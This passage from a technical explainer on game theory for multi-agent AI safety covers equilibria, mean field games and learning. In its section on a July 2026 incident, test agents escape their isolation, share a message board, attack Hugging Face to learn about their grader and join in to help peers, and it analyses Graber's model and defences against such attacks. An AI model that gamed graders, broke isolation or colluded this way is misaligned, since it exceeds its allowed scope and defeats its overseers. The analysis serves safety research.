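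They also suggest that mismatched equilibria could explain accidents in which a driver misjudges another's path or speed. Such misjudgements contribute to at least 13% of accidents in the US, according to a 2013 count. This explanation is speculative, since a driver can misjudge a speed without being wrong about who will give way.

### Finding out which equilibrium the others are playing

An agent can avoid a mismatch by working out the possible equilibria and watching which one the others follow. *MultiNash-PF* (Bhatt, Askari and colleagues, 2024) finds several equilibria in games where agents affect each other only through shared constraints. Such games are the potential games described earlier, and each local minimum of the potential is a local equilibrium. The method tries 50 rough joint paths, steers them towards low values of the potential, and groups similar ones. An ordinary solver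 then refines the average path of each group.

When two simulated vehicles swap places on an open road, there are two equilibria, one where both keep right and one where both keep left. Adding a large obstacle halfway between them raises the number found to six. In two of these the vehicles pass on opposite sides of the obstacle, and in the other four they use the same side and one waits for the other. The MultiNash-PF method found all six in six solver runs and 3.4 seconds, while starting the solver from random guesses took 18.6 runs on average and 6.7 seconds. However, MultiNash-PF finds only local equilibria and cannot guarantee that it has found them all.

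The team then had a small wheeled robot swap places with a person. The robot computed the keep-left and keep-right equilibria in advance, compared the person's path with both, and followed one once the path was clearly closer to it. In ten trials, with the person told at random which way to go, they never collided. Ten trials are too few to show a low failure rate, since a robot that failed a quarter of the time would still have a 6% chance of passing them all. The test was also easy in one respect, because the robot only had to follow the side the person had already chosen.

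Adapting is harder when both agents try to do it. On the shared service, each agent can use how fast the deviation changes to work out the other's gain. If both start at 0.268 and notice the problem at the same moment, both switch to 3.732, the best reply to 0.268. At the next check, each sees the other using 3.732 and switches back to 0.268, and the cycle repeats.

### Choosing an equilibrium in advance

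Designers can also agree on a rule for selecting an equilibrium. Engle and colleagues propose choosing the one that minimises a shared cost, such as a weighted sum of the agents' costs. At a simulated crossroads, their method sent robot 1 through first if the weight on its cost was at least one half, and robot 2 first otherwise.

The designers have to agree on the weights as well as the rule. On the shared service, equal weights select the equal split, which has a total cost of 3.10, compared with 4 for either unequal equilibrium. If agent 1's weight exceeds 63%, the rule selects the equilibrium in which agent 2 does most of the work. If each developer gives its own agent a weight of 70%, both agents use 0.268 and the service fails.

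Engle and colleagues acknowledge that a chosen equilibrium may favour some robots and give the others a reason to defect. They suggest that an outside arbitrator could set the overall cost if the robots are willing to cooperate. If the robots compete, a mediator could privately recommend an action to each one, much as a traffic light shows green to one road and red to the other.

Game theorists have proposed many other selection rules, known as refinements. *Observable Perfect Equilibrium* (2022) says they are meant for choosing between equilibria when nothing is known about the opponents. If there is any record of how the opponents play, it recommends using that instead of following a Nash equilibrium. This is sensible advice for AI agents, although an agent that intends harm can build a misleading record (see the section on worst-case guarantees).

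### Equilibria that include failures

An equilibrium can lead to failure even when every player follows it. In the game of Chicken, two drivers approach a single-lane bridge from opposite ends, and each can swerve or go straight. *Safe Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) uses a version in which both drivers get 0 if they both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1. If both go straight, they crash and each loses 10. In one equilibrium, each driver independently swerves with probability 0.9, so they crash in 1% of meetings on average.

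The shared service has a similar problem under random shocks. At the equal split, the load is beyond the breakdown level 0.3% of the time. At either unequal equilibrium, the gains add up to 4 instead of 3.1, and the time beyond that level falls to 0.006%. The equal split is fairer and has a lower total cost, but the load spends 48 times as long beyond the breakdown level. The two unequal equilibria are equally safe, so a rule that selected the safest equilibrium would not choose between them, and each agent would prefer the one in which the other does the work.

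### When one agent makes a mistake

An agent may stop following its policy because of a crash, a bug or an update. At the equal split, if one agent stops correcting, the other's gain of 1.549 is too small to control the service alone, so the deviation grows at rate 0.451 and rises from 1 to the breakdown level in 1.5 units of time.

At an unequal equilibrium, if the agent with the gain of 0.268 stops, the deviation still shrinks at rate 1.732. If the other agent stops, the deviation grows at the same rate and goes from 1 to 2 in 0.4 units of time. Under the equal split, losing either agent would therefore bring the service down, but at the unequal equilibrium only losing the higher-gain agent would. That loss leaves much less time to react than a loss under the equal split.

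Small errors are much less serious. At the equal split, both agents could lose a third of their gain and the deviation would still shrink. This matters because *trembling-hand perfect equilibrium*, a well-known refinement, only requires each player's strategy to remain a good choice when the others make mistakes with a vanishingly small probability. Ganzfried points out that a designer may want to allow for a much larger probability of mistakes when lives are at stake.

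### When agents change their policies together

The definition of Nash equilibrium considers only one player changing at a time, so it places no limit on what a coalition could gain.

Suppose a company has three AI agents that review invoices, and it pays any invoice that at least two of them approve. A dishonest supplier gives 5 points to every agent that helps pass an inflated invoice, and an agent whose approval fails loses 1 point. If all three refuse, no agent can gain by approving alone, so refusing is a Nash equilibrium in which the inflated invoice isn't paid. But any two agents can gain 5 points each by approving together, and a Nash equilibrium doesn't rule this out because it only requires that no agent can gain by changing its action alone.

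Some joint changes are beneficial. When three agents share the service and a = 2, there is an equilibrium in which each agent uses a gain of 1 and has a cost of 1. If two of them agree to use 1.618, their costs fall to 0.81 each, the third agent's cost falls to 0.45, and the deviation shrinks more than twice as fast. A coalition can make the system safer or more dangerous, depending on what its members have in common.

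A *strong Nash equilibrium* rules out joint changes that benefit everyone in the group making them, but many games have no such equilibrium. None of the three equilibria of the two-agent service qualifies, because both agents would gain if each corrected slightly more. Policies can also change together without any agreement, as when one faulty update alters several agents that run on the same underlying model.

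### Guarding against the worst case

Designers who can't establish all five premises have several alternatives, which differ in how much they assume about the other agents. A *security strategy* assumes the least, because it needs only a bound on what the others can do.

For the shared service, suppose the worst agent 2 can do is stop helping. Agent 1's security strategy is then the policy it would use alone, with a gain of 4.236, and the deviation shrinks at rate 2.236 without any help. If agent 2 might also push the wrong way with a gain of up to 1, agent 1's security gain rises to 6.16.

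An agent that makes the service safe by itself incurs a higher cost and ends up doing nearly all the work. When agent 1 uses the security gain of 4.236 and agent 2 uses a gain of 1.549, agent 1's cost is 2.50, compared with 1.55 at the equal split. Once agent 2 observes agent 1's gain, its best reply is to cut its own gain to 0.21, which raises agent 1's cost to 3.87.

A security strategy also protects against coalitions, because it treats the other agents as one opponent. The bound has to cover everything they could do together. Agent 1's gain of 4.236 is enough against one partner with a gain of −1, but not against three.

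### Assuming that others are usually rational

Ganzfried proposes a compromise between equilibrium and worst-case play. In an *ε-safe equilibrium*, with probability ε the opponent tries to minimise the agent's payoff, and otherwise it plays its own best response. The agent plays its best response to this mixture. With ε = 0 this is a Nash equilibrium, and with ε = 1 the agent plays its security strategy. Ganzfried proves that an ε-safe equilibrium exists in every game with finitely many players and actions. Computing one is at least as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium, for which nobody knows a fast general method.

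Even a non-malicious opponent can make ε matter. Ganzfried notes that it may be using a different model of the game, solving the game inexactly, or playing a different equilibrium.

In Chicken, the agent still swerves 90% of the time if ε is at most 0.1, and always swerves if ε is higher. Its strategy stays the same up to 0.1 because the opponent is assumed to compensate for its hostile behavior when it isn't hostile. If the opponent is hostile 5% of the time and always goes straight then, it goes straight less often the rest of the time, which keeps the total at 10%. A real opponent may not make this adjustment. If it went straight 10% of the time when not hostile, the total would be 14.5%, and the agent would do better to always swerve.

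The same thing happens in Ganzfried's security game, in which a defender protects one of three targets and an attacker chooses one to attack. The defender's Nash strategy remains part of an ε-safe equilibrium up to ε = 0.314, so a designer who thinks the attacker is irrational 30% of the time may get the same strategy as one who is certain the attacker is rational. That strategy is risky. His payoff table implies that the defender's expected payoff is −0.96 if the attacker plays the equilibrium, but −3.06 if the attacker always chooses the first target. The security strategy guarantees −0.96 whatever the attacker does. In this game, worst-case play therefore does as well as the Nash strategy against an equilibrium attacker, although Ganzfried argues that it is usually far too conservative.

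Ganzfried's approach lets a designer who has a model of how the opponent might fail use that model in place of the worst case. In the shared service, suppose there is a 1% chance that agent 2 never helps, and agent 1 has to choose one gain and keep it. Any gain of 2 or less then has an infinite expected cost, because the deviation could grow forever. If agent 2 otherwise uses a gain of 1.549, agent 1's best gain is 2.28. That choice adds only 9% to agent 1's cost when agent 2 does its share.

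But in a safe equilibrium, agent 2 also responds to agent 1. Its best reply to a gain of 2.28 is only 0.76, so agent 1 has to raise its gain, and agent 2 then lowers its own further. The only gains that are best replies to each other are about 3.74 for agent 1 and 0.27 for agent 2. By guarding against a 1% risk, agent 1 has eliminated the equal split and left this unequal one as the only equilibrium.

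### Assuming that hostility is temporary

Chiu, Fridovich-Keil and Tomlin (2020), in *Encoding Defensive Driving as a Dynamic Nash Game*, limit how long other drivers are hostile rather than how likely they are to be hostile. Their planner computes an equilibrium of a game in which other drivers try to get as close as possible for the first few seconds, as if distracted, and then drive normally. The other drivers' cost functions change partway through the game to produce this switch. Only the planner's car is responsible for keeping its distance.

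In one simulation, a car meets an oncoming car on a two-lane road. When the planner assumes no hostile period, the car hardly leaves its path because the planner expects the other driver to make way. When it assumes a hostile period of 5 seconds, the car moves outwards early. This small adjustment is enough because the imagined driver could then reach the car only after the hostile period ends, and so stops trying. Each plan covered 15 seconds and took less than half a second to compute.

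This approach can reduce the gap needed between the two drones from the earlier sections. The rear drone can brake at 3 metres per second squared and is closing at 4 metres per second. If the front drone might brake at 2 metres per second squared for as long as it likes, the rear drone needs a gap of 8 metres. If the front drone brakes for only one second and then flies steadily, 5 metres is enough. The approach also works in some cases where a full worst-case guarantee is impossible. If the front drone can brake at 4 metres per second squared, no gap is safe against unlimited braking, but 8.7 metres is enough if it brakes for only one second.

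The protection disappears if the hostility lasts longer than expected. If the rear drone keeps a gap of 5 metres and the front drone continues braking at 2 metres per second squared, they collide after 1.6 seconds at 2.4 metres per second. The planner regularly replans, each time assuming a new period of hostility, but the new plan may come too late to avoid a crash.

The choice of the hostile period is therefore crucial. Chiu and colleagues suggest, as one option, the longest period that keeps the car's plan close enough to its normal one. This keeps the car efficient, but it sets the period by how much the precaution disrupts the plan. Data on how long drivers stay distracted would be a better basis. The solver also finds only local equilibria, so the imagined driver may not be the most dangerous one, and the researchers tested the method only in simulation.

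### Keeping the constraint while agents adjust

Agents sometimes reach an equilibrium by gradually adjusting their decisions while the system is running. Even if the equilibrium satisfies a shared safety constraint, the agents may violate it along the way. *Safe distributed generalized Nash equilibrium seeking via control barrier functions* (Meng, Li and Pavel, 2026) gives a method that prevents these violations.

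Take the two shopping agents that share an account with $80, and suppose each would most like to spend $50. Each continuously adjusts its planned spending xᵢ to reduce its cost, ½(xᵢ − 50)². In the standard method, both agents also respond to a common price λ, which increases while their total is over the limit:

dxᵢ/dt = 50 − xᵢ − λ

The price starts at zero and doesn't rise until total spending passes $80. The agents are still increasing their spending at that point, so the total peaks at about $89 before settling at $80. If they were placing real orders as they went, they would have overdrawn the account.

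Meng and colleagues instead choose the price at each moment so that the total approaches the limit more slowly as it gets closer:

d(x₁ + x₂)/dt ≤ α (80 − x₁ − x₂)

This is the control barrier condition from the section on safety filters, applied to the agents' joint decision. With α = 1, the price is 10 from the start, each agent's spending rises smoothly towards $40, and the total never exceeds $80. The agents can calculate their prices by exchanging messages with their neighbours, without a central controller. In a simulation of four companies sharing three markets with limited capacity, the standard method exceeded a capacity limit almost immediately, while the new method never did.

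The proof covers agents that start within the limits, adjust continuously and face linear constraints. Their costs must also satisfy a condition called strong monotonicity, which ensures that there is only one equilibrium with a common price. This condition excludes games like the shared service at a = 2, where the agents could fail by choosing different equilibria.

The method also requires every agent to follow it. Suppose agent 2 reports the agreed price of 10 to agent 1 but ignores it when spending. Agent 1 still settles at $40 because it can't detect this from the messages, while agent 2 moves toward $50. Their total passes $80 after 2.2 units of time and ends up close to $90.

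## Large populations of agents: mean field games

The equilibrium solvers described so far handle about eight agents at most, but thousands of AI agents may use a popular online service. A *mean field game* avoids solving a coupled value equation for every agent by replacing the other agents with their aggregate behaviour. Each agent then only has to predict something like the average load on the service.

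According to *A Probabilistic approach to classical solutions of the master equation* (2014), Lasry and Lions introduced the theory of mean field games in the mid-2000s, at the same time as Huang, Caines and Malhamé. The name comes from statistical physics, where the same mean field approximation gives workable equations for very large systems.

### Two equations that have to agree

Suppose 1,000 agents send requests to a service. One agent's request rate is x, and the average rate over all agents is R. An agent would like to send 100 requests a minute if the service were idle, and one fewer for each request that the average agent sends, because a busy service answers slowly. Its target is therefore 100 − R. It changes its rate at speed u, and pays

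J = ∫ [ (x − 100 + R)² + u² ] dt.

(This example is again an illustration with plain arithmetic.)

If every agent expects the others to send nothing, each aims for 100 and the average becomes 100, so the expectation is wrong. Expecting an average of 100 is also wrong, because each agent then aims for zero. In the long run, only an expected average of 50 is correct, because agents that expect 50 also choose 50. *On the population size in stochastic differential games* (2023) uses the term *consistency condition* for the requirement that agents' best responses produce the population behaviour they assume.

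Since the average changes over time, the agents have to predict its whole future path. This takes two equations that run in opposite directions. The individual's value equation runs backwards from the future, because the best choice now depends on how busy the service will be later. The population equation runs forwards from the present, because the agents' current rates and choices determine the next average. *Some remarks on Mean Field Games* (2018), which Lasry and Lions co-wrote, gives the general versions. The backward one is a Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation, the single-player counterpart of the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation. The forward one is a Fokker-Planck equation, which tracks how the players are distributed over the possible states.

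In the example, the value equation gives the policy u = y − x, where

y(t) = ∫ₜ^∞ e^−(τ−t) (100 − R(τ)) dτ

is a weighted average of the agent's future targets, with the nearest ones counting most. If everyone follows this policy, the average obeys dR/dt = y − R. Starting from an idle service, the only path that satisfies both equations is R = 50(1 − e^−1.41t). The agents initially aim for 70.7 requests a minute. They don't aim for 100, even though the service is empty, because they foresee that the others are about to arrive.

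### When the approximation holds

*Linear-Quadratic Mean Field Games in Hilbert spaces* (2024) lists three conditions under which a solution of the mean field game is an *ε-Nash equilibrium* of the real game with finitely many players. The players must be similar, they must affect each other only through their overall distribution, and each must be too small to move that distribution alone. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player can gain more than a small amount ε by changing only its own policy, and ε can be smaller when the population is larger.

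A single player can still have a significant effect in a large population. In the request example, an agent that sends 10 more requests a minute raises the average by only 0.01. But if one company runs 200 of the 1,000 agents with a single policy, the same change to that policy raises the average by 2, so the company acts as one large player. On the shared service of the earlier sections, the agents' pushes add up rather than being averaged, so each push has its full effect however many agents there are.

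Similarity can also create a safety problem. Suppose each agent's rate varies randomly around 50 with a standard deviation of 20. If the variations are independent, they nearly cancel, and the average has a standard deviation of only 0.63. But if one faulty update shifts all the agents together, the average moves by the full amount. Mathematicians call such a shared shock *common noise*. The pair of equations above assumes there is none, because with common noise the population no longer has a single predictable path. Agents built on the same model satisfy the similarity condition well, but they are also the most likely to suffer shared shocks.

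### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking abilities of tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to share a message board, and about 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt reviewed the agents' messages and transcripts in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The three work for METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI.

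Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. They soon had another way to produce correct answers, but they believed the automated grader would check how they had obtained them. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked mainly to learn how the grader worked. The published description of the test included a check on how answers were obtained, but the grader OpenAI was running did not, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

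*Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety* (Graber, 2026) models the incident as a mean field game. It is a single-author preprint dated October 2. Graber, a mathematician at Baylor University, discloses substantial help from language models with the code, the literature search and the drafting. Readers can check the main theorem by hand, but the comparisons with data depend on code that Graber has released.

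### A threshold for attacking

In the model, each agent on the board decides whether and when to join the attack before its run ends, and it cannot undo the decision. A passing score is worth 1 and a failing score 0. Write b for the agent's belief that the grader checks how it got its answer. An agent that never attacks passes only if the grader doesn't check, so its chance of passing is 1 − b. Three hourly rates then determine whether attacking pays:

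- h is the perceived hazard, the rate at which an attacker expects to be caught and score nothing.
- s is what one attacker can change, the rate at which it expects to make its own record acceptable to the grader.
- m is what the group can change. It combines how fast the group could find a method that works for everyone, how much the agent cares about that shared benefit, and how many agents are on the board at its peak.

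Over a short time dt, an attacker succeeds alone with probability s dt. Its chance of passing rises from 1 − b to 1, a gain of b. It is caught with probability h dt and loses the 1 − b it already had. With the credit for helping the group included, attacking pays when

b (s + m) > (1 − b) h, which is the same as b > h/(h + s + m).

With h = 0.2, s = 0.05 and m = 0.15, the threshold is 0.5. An agent with a belief of 0.4 compares an hourly gain of 0.08 with an hourly loss of 0.12 and stays out. An agent with a belief of 0.6 attacks, because its hourly gain is 0.12 and its hourly loss is 0.08.

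This comparison is for a single moment, but Graber proves that the same threshold holds for the whole run. The total gain from attacking is at most the sum of the gains at each moment of the agent's remaining time, with later gains counting less. If none of these gains is positive, the total can't be either. Other attackers don't change this, because a general method would also work for the agents that stayed out. Below the threshold, the only Nash equilibrium is therefore for nobody to attack. With only one equilibrium, the agents can't fail by playing different ones, as the two agents on the shared service could.

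Above h/(h + s), which is 0.8 here, every agent attacks at some point in its run. Between 0.5 and 0.8, some may attack while others never do.

### Which guarantees need no knowledge of the agents

The formula holds for any values of h, s and m, because the proof never uses their sizes. But the threshold it gives depends on these values, and nobody has measured them for the agents in the incident. A designer who doesn't know the values can still rely on two extreme cases.

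If the agents are certain that the grader doesn't check, b is zero. They expect to pass anyway, so an attack could only add risk. This holds regardless of how capable they are, how much they fear being caught or how much they care about the group.

If attackers cannot change the record, s and m are both zero and the threshold rises to 1. An attack again brings only risk, so no agent that sees some hazard attacks at any belief short of certainty. Partial protection also helps. With h = 0.2, cutting s and m to a tenth of their values raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.91.

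Telling agents that nobody will check would make the evaluation useless for detecting cheating. But the more the agents trust the check, the more they gain by tampering with the evidence, if they can reach it. In one set of Graber's simulations, no agent tampered when its belief in the check was 0.20, about two thirds did at 0.28, and all did by 0.40. Graber therefore recommends keeping these records out of the agents' reach.

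Designers can also raise the perceived hazard, for example with decoy records that set off an alarm when an agent touches them. The hazard needed to deter an attack is b(s + m)/(1 − b). With s + m = 0.2, it rises from 0.2 at a belief of b = 0.5 to 1.8 at b = 0.9. Agents would probably lower their estimate of the hazard if they saw others attack for days without consequences. In the incident, OpenAI's monitoring raised no alert until July 19, a week after activity on the board had died down.

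Graber concedes that the result about unreachable records is close to true by definition, because the only use of an attack in the model is to change the record. Real agents may attack for other reasons. Of the 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 wanted information about the grader or access to it, but 89 also wanted a solution to their task or data from earlier runs. A protected record might not have deterred an agent that still hoped to find a legitimate solution. The theorem also assumes that agents weigh gains against risks, so it does not cover an agent that attacks by mistake or because another agent told it to.

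### Substitutes and complements

An action is a *strategic substitute* if it becomes less attractive as others do more of it, and a *strategic complement* if it becomes more attractive. Sending requests in the example above is a substitute. Withdrawing money in a bank run is a complement, because each withdrawal makes it more urgent for the remaining customers to withdraw.

Most of the agents on the board joined the attack within a day, which looks like a bank run. But in Graber's basic model, attacks are substitutes over the range of beliefs that matters. When more agents attack, waiting becomes more attractive, because they would find a general method sooner and everyone could use it. The model can still produce a sudden rush if a public event pushes many agents over their thresholds at once, so a rush doesn't show that agents attacked because others did.

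The distinction matters for safety because complements tend to create several equilibria. Graber found only one equilibrium at each of 4,236 settings of the basic model. In an extended version, attackers can also make a discovery that raises s for everyone. More attackers bring the discovery sooner, which makes attacking more attractive, so attacking becomes partly a complement. About 9% of the settings in that version had two equilibria. In one case, the two equilibria were no agents attacking and 70% of agents attacking.

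Suppose the discovery raises s from 0.05 to 0.45, which lowers the threshold from 0.5 to 0.25. Agents with a belief of 0.4 would not start an attack, and without attackers nobody makes the discovery. But if an attack begins for some other reason and leads to the discovery, all of these agents now do better by attacking. A measure strong enough to prevent an attack may therefore be too weak to stop one, so prevention has to be in place before an attack starts.

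### How well the model fits

Graber tested the model against the timelines that Wijk and colleagues published for each agent. Of 1,206 agents, 684 have a recorded time for joining the attack. For 32 hours on July 9 and 10, a steady 22% of the agents then on the board were attacking. On July 11 the share rose to about 92% within 13 hours.

Graber chose six features of this record as targets. The table compares them with the basic model and the paper's last version, which takes the times of key discoveries from the record and gives the agents different beliefs.

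| | Record | Basic model | Last version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that ever attacked | 57% | 54% | 58% |
| Share attacking during the plateau | 22% | no plateau | 21% |
| Half of those present attacking (July 11, UTC) | 09:30 | 09:30 | 11:30 |
| Share attacking late in the episode | 92% | 71% | 83% |
| Most agents joining in one hour | 100 | 309 | 117 |
| Attackers' median remaining time on arrival, relative to non-attackers' | 3.9 times | 1.3 times | 2.9 times |
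| Typical error in the cumulative share | – | 5.4 points | 2.1 points |

The basic model fits worse than a plain S-shaped curve with three adjustable numbers, which has a typical error of 4.3 points and does not explain the agents' behavior. The model's main failure is that it did not produce the plateau at any of the 3,454 settings for which the calculation converged. All agents in this model share one belief, and the number on the board hardly changed during the plateau, so only the time they had left could separate a lasting minority from the rest. The model could keep 22% attacking only if nearly everyone attacked eventually.

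Graber then let the attackers make the discoveries themselves. A single discovery typically came 11 hours after the rush it was supposed to cause, and a gradual build-up of discoveries lagged by about 20 hours. Nobody searches until someone attacks, and agents that expect useful discoveries prefer to wait while others take the risk. A few settings seemed to match the record at hourly time steps, but the match disappeared when Graber used shorter steps.

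The fit improved once Graber took six discoveries from the record as given and let beliefs vary. In the last version the group term m is zero, so the threshold is h/(h + s). The hazard h starts at ten times s, and each discovery doubles s. The table shows the resulting thresholds and the share of agents whose belief exceeds each one. (The figures follow by plain arithmetic from Graber's fitted values.)

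| Discoveries so far | Time of the latest (UTC) | Threshold | Agents above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.91 | 19% |
| 1 | July 10, 09:40 | 0.83 | 21% |
| 2 | July 10, 11:55 | 0.71 | 26% |
| 3 | July 11, 04:40 | 0.56 | 35% |
| 4 | July 11, 08:20 | 0.38 | 49% |
| 5 | July 11, 11:10 | 0.24 | 67% |
| 6 | July 11, 16:00 | 0.14 | 85% |

The agents that are almost certain of a check attack from the start and form the plateau. The next discoveries lead the others to join in groups, but about 15% never do, so the model falls short of the 92% seen late in the episode. With this family of belief distributions, settings that came closer to 92% made the plateau too low or the total number of attackers too high.

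### Did the agents influence each other?

In the last version, no agent's choice affects any other agent's payoff. Graber acknowledges that this is no longer a game, even though it explains the participation curve better than the versions with coupling do. This result is notable because the paper set out to show the use of mean field games. It also makes the bank-run explanation less plausible.

It doesn't mean the agents would have done the same without contact, because they learned of the discoveries through the message board. Even a model without coupled payoffs must therefore include the communication. A designer who had isolated the agents would have cut off that information.

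The good fit is also weaker evidence than it looks. The six discovery times largely determine when the rush happens, and the S-shaped curve does not use them. Even so, only 88 of the 3,001 converged settings without foresight of the discoveries fit better than that curve. The discovery times are also approximate, because Wijk and colleagues had to reconstruct many of them and relied heavily on AI agents that made some errors in the analysis.

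Nobody has measured the beliefs either. When m is zero, an agent attacks if b/(1 − b) exceeds h/s. Agents with identical beliefs but different fears of being caught would therefore join in the same order as agents who differ only in their beliefs, and the participation record alone couldn't distinguish the two cases. Differences in how readily agents follow requests might also produce a similar record. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical, but joined partly because they were inclined to help their peers. Graber suggests checking the transcripts to see whether about a fifth of the agents were nearly certain that the grader would check.

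Graber still concludes that the coupling explains which agents attacked and how an attack can persist at beliefs too low to start one. The version without coupling also reproduces the attackers' longer remaining time, which undercuts the first claim. The second is a property of the theory, but none of the equilibria in which an attack sustained itself this way still matched the record once Graber refined the time steps.

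### A few influential agents

By Graber's account, only about a dozen agents made the discoveries, while around a hundred reproduced and packaged the results and about 700 used them. One coordinator sent roughly 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues sampled at random, 9 had received work that traced back to that coordinator.

Such agents break the condition that every player is small, so Graber treats the model as a description only of the 700 that responded. For the same reason, the model couldn't predict the timing of the discoveries. It made the rate of discovery proportional to the number of attackers, but the rate depended on what a few particular agents were doing.

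Mean field theory can include an influential agent as a *major player*, whose choices change the conditions for all the other agents. *A Probabilistic Approach to Mean Field Games with Major and Minor Players* (2014) reduces the problem to a game between the major player and one representative minor player. The consistency condition still applies, but the distribution of the minor players depends on what has happened to the major player.

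In the request example, suppose a company that runs 200 of the 1,000 agents raises their rate from 50 requests a minute to 100 and keeps it there. The other 800 agents eventually cut their rates from 50 to 44.4. If a single independent agent made the same change, the others would each cut their rate by less than 0.03 requests a minute.

If a few agents have this much influence, monitoring or stopping them could be far more effective than treating every agent alike. In Graber's last version, stopping the process after the fourth discovery would have left 49% of the agents above the threshold instead of 85%. The incident is not a clean test of this, because the attack may have died down for other reasons. It did so after the eleven most important coordinators had all left by early July 12, but 246 runs also ended within the same fifteen minutes that night, apparently because an outside process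 killed them, and the attack had failed to produce useful results.

Graber knows of no theory for a major player whose influence comes from an irreversible public breakthrough, and leaves that model to future work. It is also unclear whether the 700 agents responded only to what was on the board. If agents who had been given work by a coordinator attacked earlier than others with the same arrival time and remaining time, individual relationships mattered even among the 700. The published timeline does not record who received assignments, so only METR or OpenAI could supply the data to test this.

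## Agents that learn may never reach the equilibrium

In the earlier sections, a solver or a proof supplied the equilibrium and the agents followed it. But AI agents usually get their policies from training, and each one learns while the others are changing too. Training may never reach an equilibrium, even if one exists. If it does reach one, the system still has to stay out of the failure set until then.

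### Gradient play

The simplest model of agents that learn together is *gradient play*, in which every agent repeatedly adjusts its own policy in the direction that lowers its own cost. On the shared service, each update is

kᵢ → kᵢ − γ ∂Jᵢ/∂kᵢ

where γ is a small step size. The slope ∂Jᵢ/∂kᵢ is the rise in agent i's cost per unit increase in its own gain while the other gain stays put. Policy-gradient methods, a standard family of reinforcement learning algorithms, amount to gradient play when several agents use them at once, except that real agents have to estimate the slope from trial runs.

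Take the version of the service with a = 2 and q = 1, and write r = k₁ + k₂ − 2 for the rate at which a deviation decays. Agent 1's cost from x = 1 is (1 + k₁²)/(2r), and its slope is

∂J₁/∂k₁ = ½ − (1 + (k₂ − 2)²)/(2r²).

If both gains are 1.5, each slope is −0.125, so with a step size of 0.01 both agents raise their gains by 0.00125. The gains stop changing only where both slopes are zero. This happens at the three equilibria found earlier, where both agents use 1.549, or one uses 3.732 and the other 0.268. (The figures for the shared service are again plain arithmetic.)

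To find out which of these attract learners, suppose the gains are slightly off an equilibrium. Each agent's slope then depends on both errors. The *Jacobian* of gradient play is the table of these effects:

| | Per unit rise in k₁ | Per unit rise in k₂ |
|---|---|---|
| **Change in agent 1's slope** | 1/r | k₁/r² |
| **Change in agent 2's slope** | k₂/r² | 1/r |

Its eigenvalues are 1/r ± √(k₁k₂)/r². Each eigenvalue λ belongs to a particular combination of the two errors, and every update multiplies that combination by 1 − γλ. With a small step size, the combination shrinks if λ is positive and grows if λ is negative. (In larger games the eigenvalues can be complex numbers, and then the sign of the real part decides.)

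At the unequal equilibria, the eigenvalues are 0.75 and 0.25, so small errors die out and learners settle there. At the equal split, the eigenvalues are 2.20 and −0.38, so an error in the sum of the gains dies out quickly, but any difference between the gains grows. This makes the equal split a *saddle point* of the learning process.

### Why the equal split falls apart

At the equal split, neither agent can do better by changing only its own policy, but the pair drifts away because each agent responds to the other's error with a larger one. If agent 1's gain is 0.01 too high, agent 2's best reply is 0.014 too low, and agent 1's best reply to that is 0.020 too high. At an unequal equilibrium, the same two steps shrink an error of 0.01 to 0.0025.

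Two agents that learn at the same speed reach the equal split only if they start with exactly equal gains. Otherwise, the one that starts with the higher gain ends up with a gain of 3.732 and does nearly all the correcting. If the starting gains are random, an exact tie has probability zero, so the learners almost surely avoid the equal split. This happens whenever a² is greater than q, which is also when the unequal equilibria exist.

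The gains separate slowly at first. With a step size of 0.01, a difference of 0.001 between them takes about 1,200 updates to grow to 0.1. The gains hardly move for most of that time, so a designer watching the training curves could easily conclude that the agents had converged.

As calculated earlier, the unequal outcome keeps the load below the breakdown level more reliably but leaves much less time to react if the busier agent stops. Which agent becomes the busier one depends on which happened to start slightly higher. A designer who tested the system only at the equal split would have tested policies that the agents later abandon.

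### Random games in which learners avoid the equilibrium

Learners on the shared service at least settle somewhere. Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues (2019) showed in *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games* that learners can fail to settle once the state consists of two numbers.

Mazumdar and colleagues studied two-player games in discrete time in which each player learns two gains. They varied three of the second player's parameters: its effect on the state, its penalty for deviations and its penalty for effort. For each setting, they drew 1,000 random sets of dynamics, computed an equilibrium of each game and used the eigenvalues of the Jacobian to check whether it was a saddle. Between 0 and 25% of the equilibria were saddles, depending on the setting. They proved that players who start at random near such an equilibrium almost surely fail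 to reach it, however small their learning steps.

They also proved that gradient play in these games has no resting points other than equilibria. So if a game's only equilibrium is a saddle, the players can't settle on any fixed policies. In two of the games, the researchers started both players close to the equilibrium, and the players moved away and ended up in a cycle, the same one from different starting points. Certain learning rules also cycle in some simpler games, such as rock-paper-scissors, but the players' average strategy there is the equilibrium. In these two games, averaging the players' policies would not have given the equilibrium.

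The 25% is a share of artificial games and depends on how the researchers sampled them, so it doesn't estimate how often real agents would fail to converge. The researchers also report a range of settings with no games where agents fail to converge. As printed, that range overlaps with settings where they report at least 5%, so one of the statements probably contains a misprint.

A cycle is not in itself a safety failure. The players' costs stay finite throughout the cycle, which in these games means that deviations would die out under any pair of policies on it, if that pair were held fixed. But a designer who checks the safety of only the equilibrium policies learns nothing about the policies on the cycle.

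### Where learning does converge

A zero-sum game cannot have saddles of this kind, because the players' interests conflict. Suppose each player has one number to learn. Whatever lowers one player's cost raises the other's, so the rows of the Jacobian have the form (α, β) and (−β, δ), where α and δ measure how sharply each player's own cost curves upwards. If α and δ are positive, both eigenvalues have positive real parts, whatever β is. Mazumdar and colleagues note that gradient play in zero-sum linear-quadratic games therefore always converges if it starts close enough to the equilibrium. But in rock-paper-scissors the curvature is zero, so players who take very small steps circle the equilibrium without getting closer.

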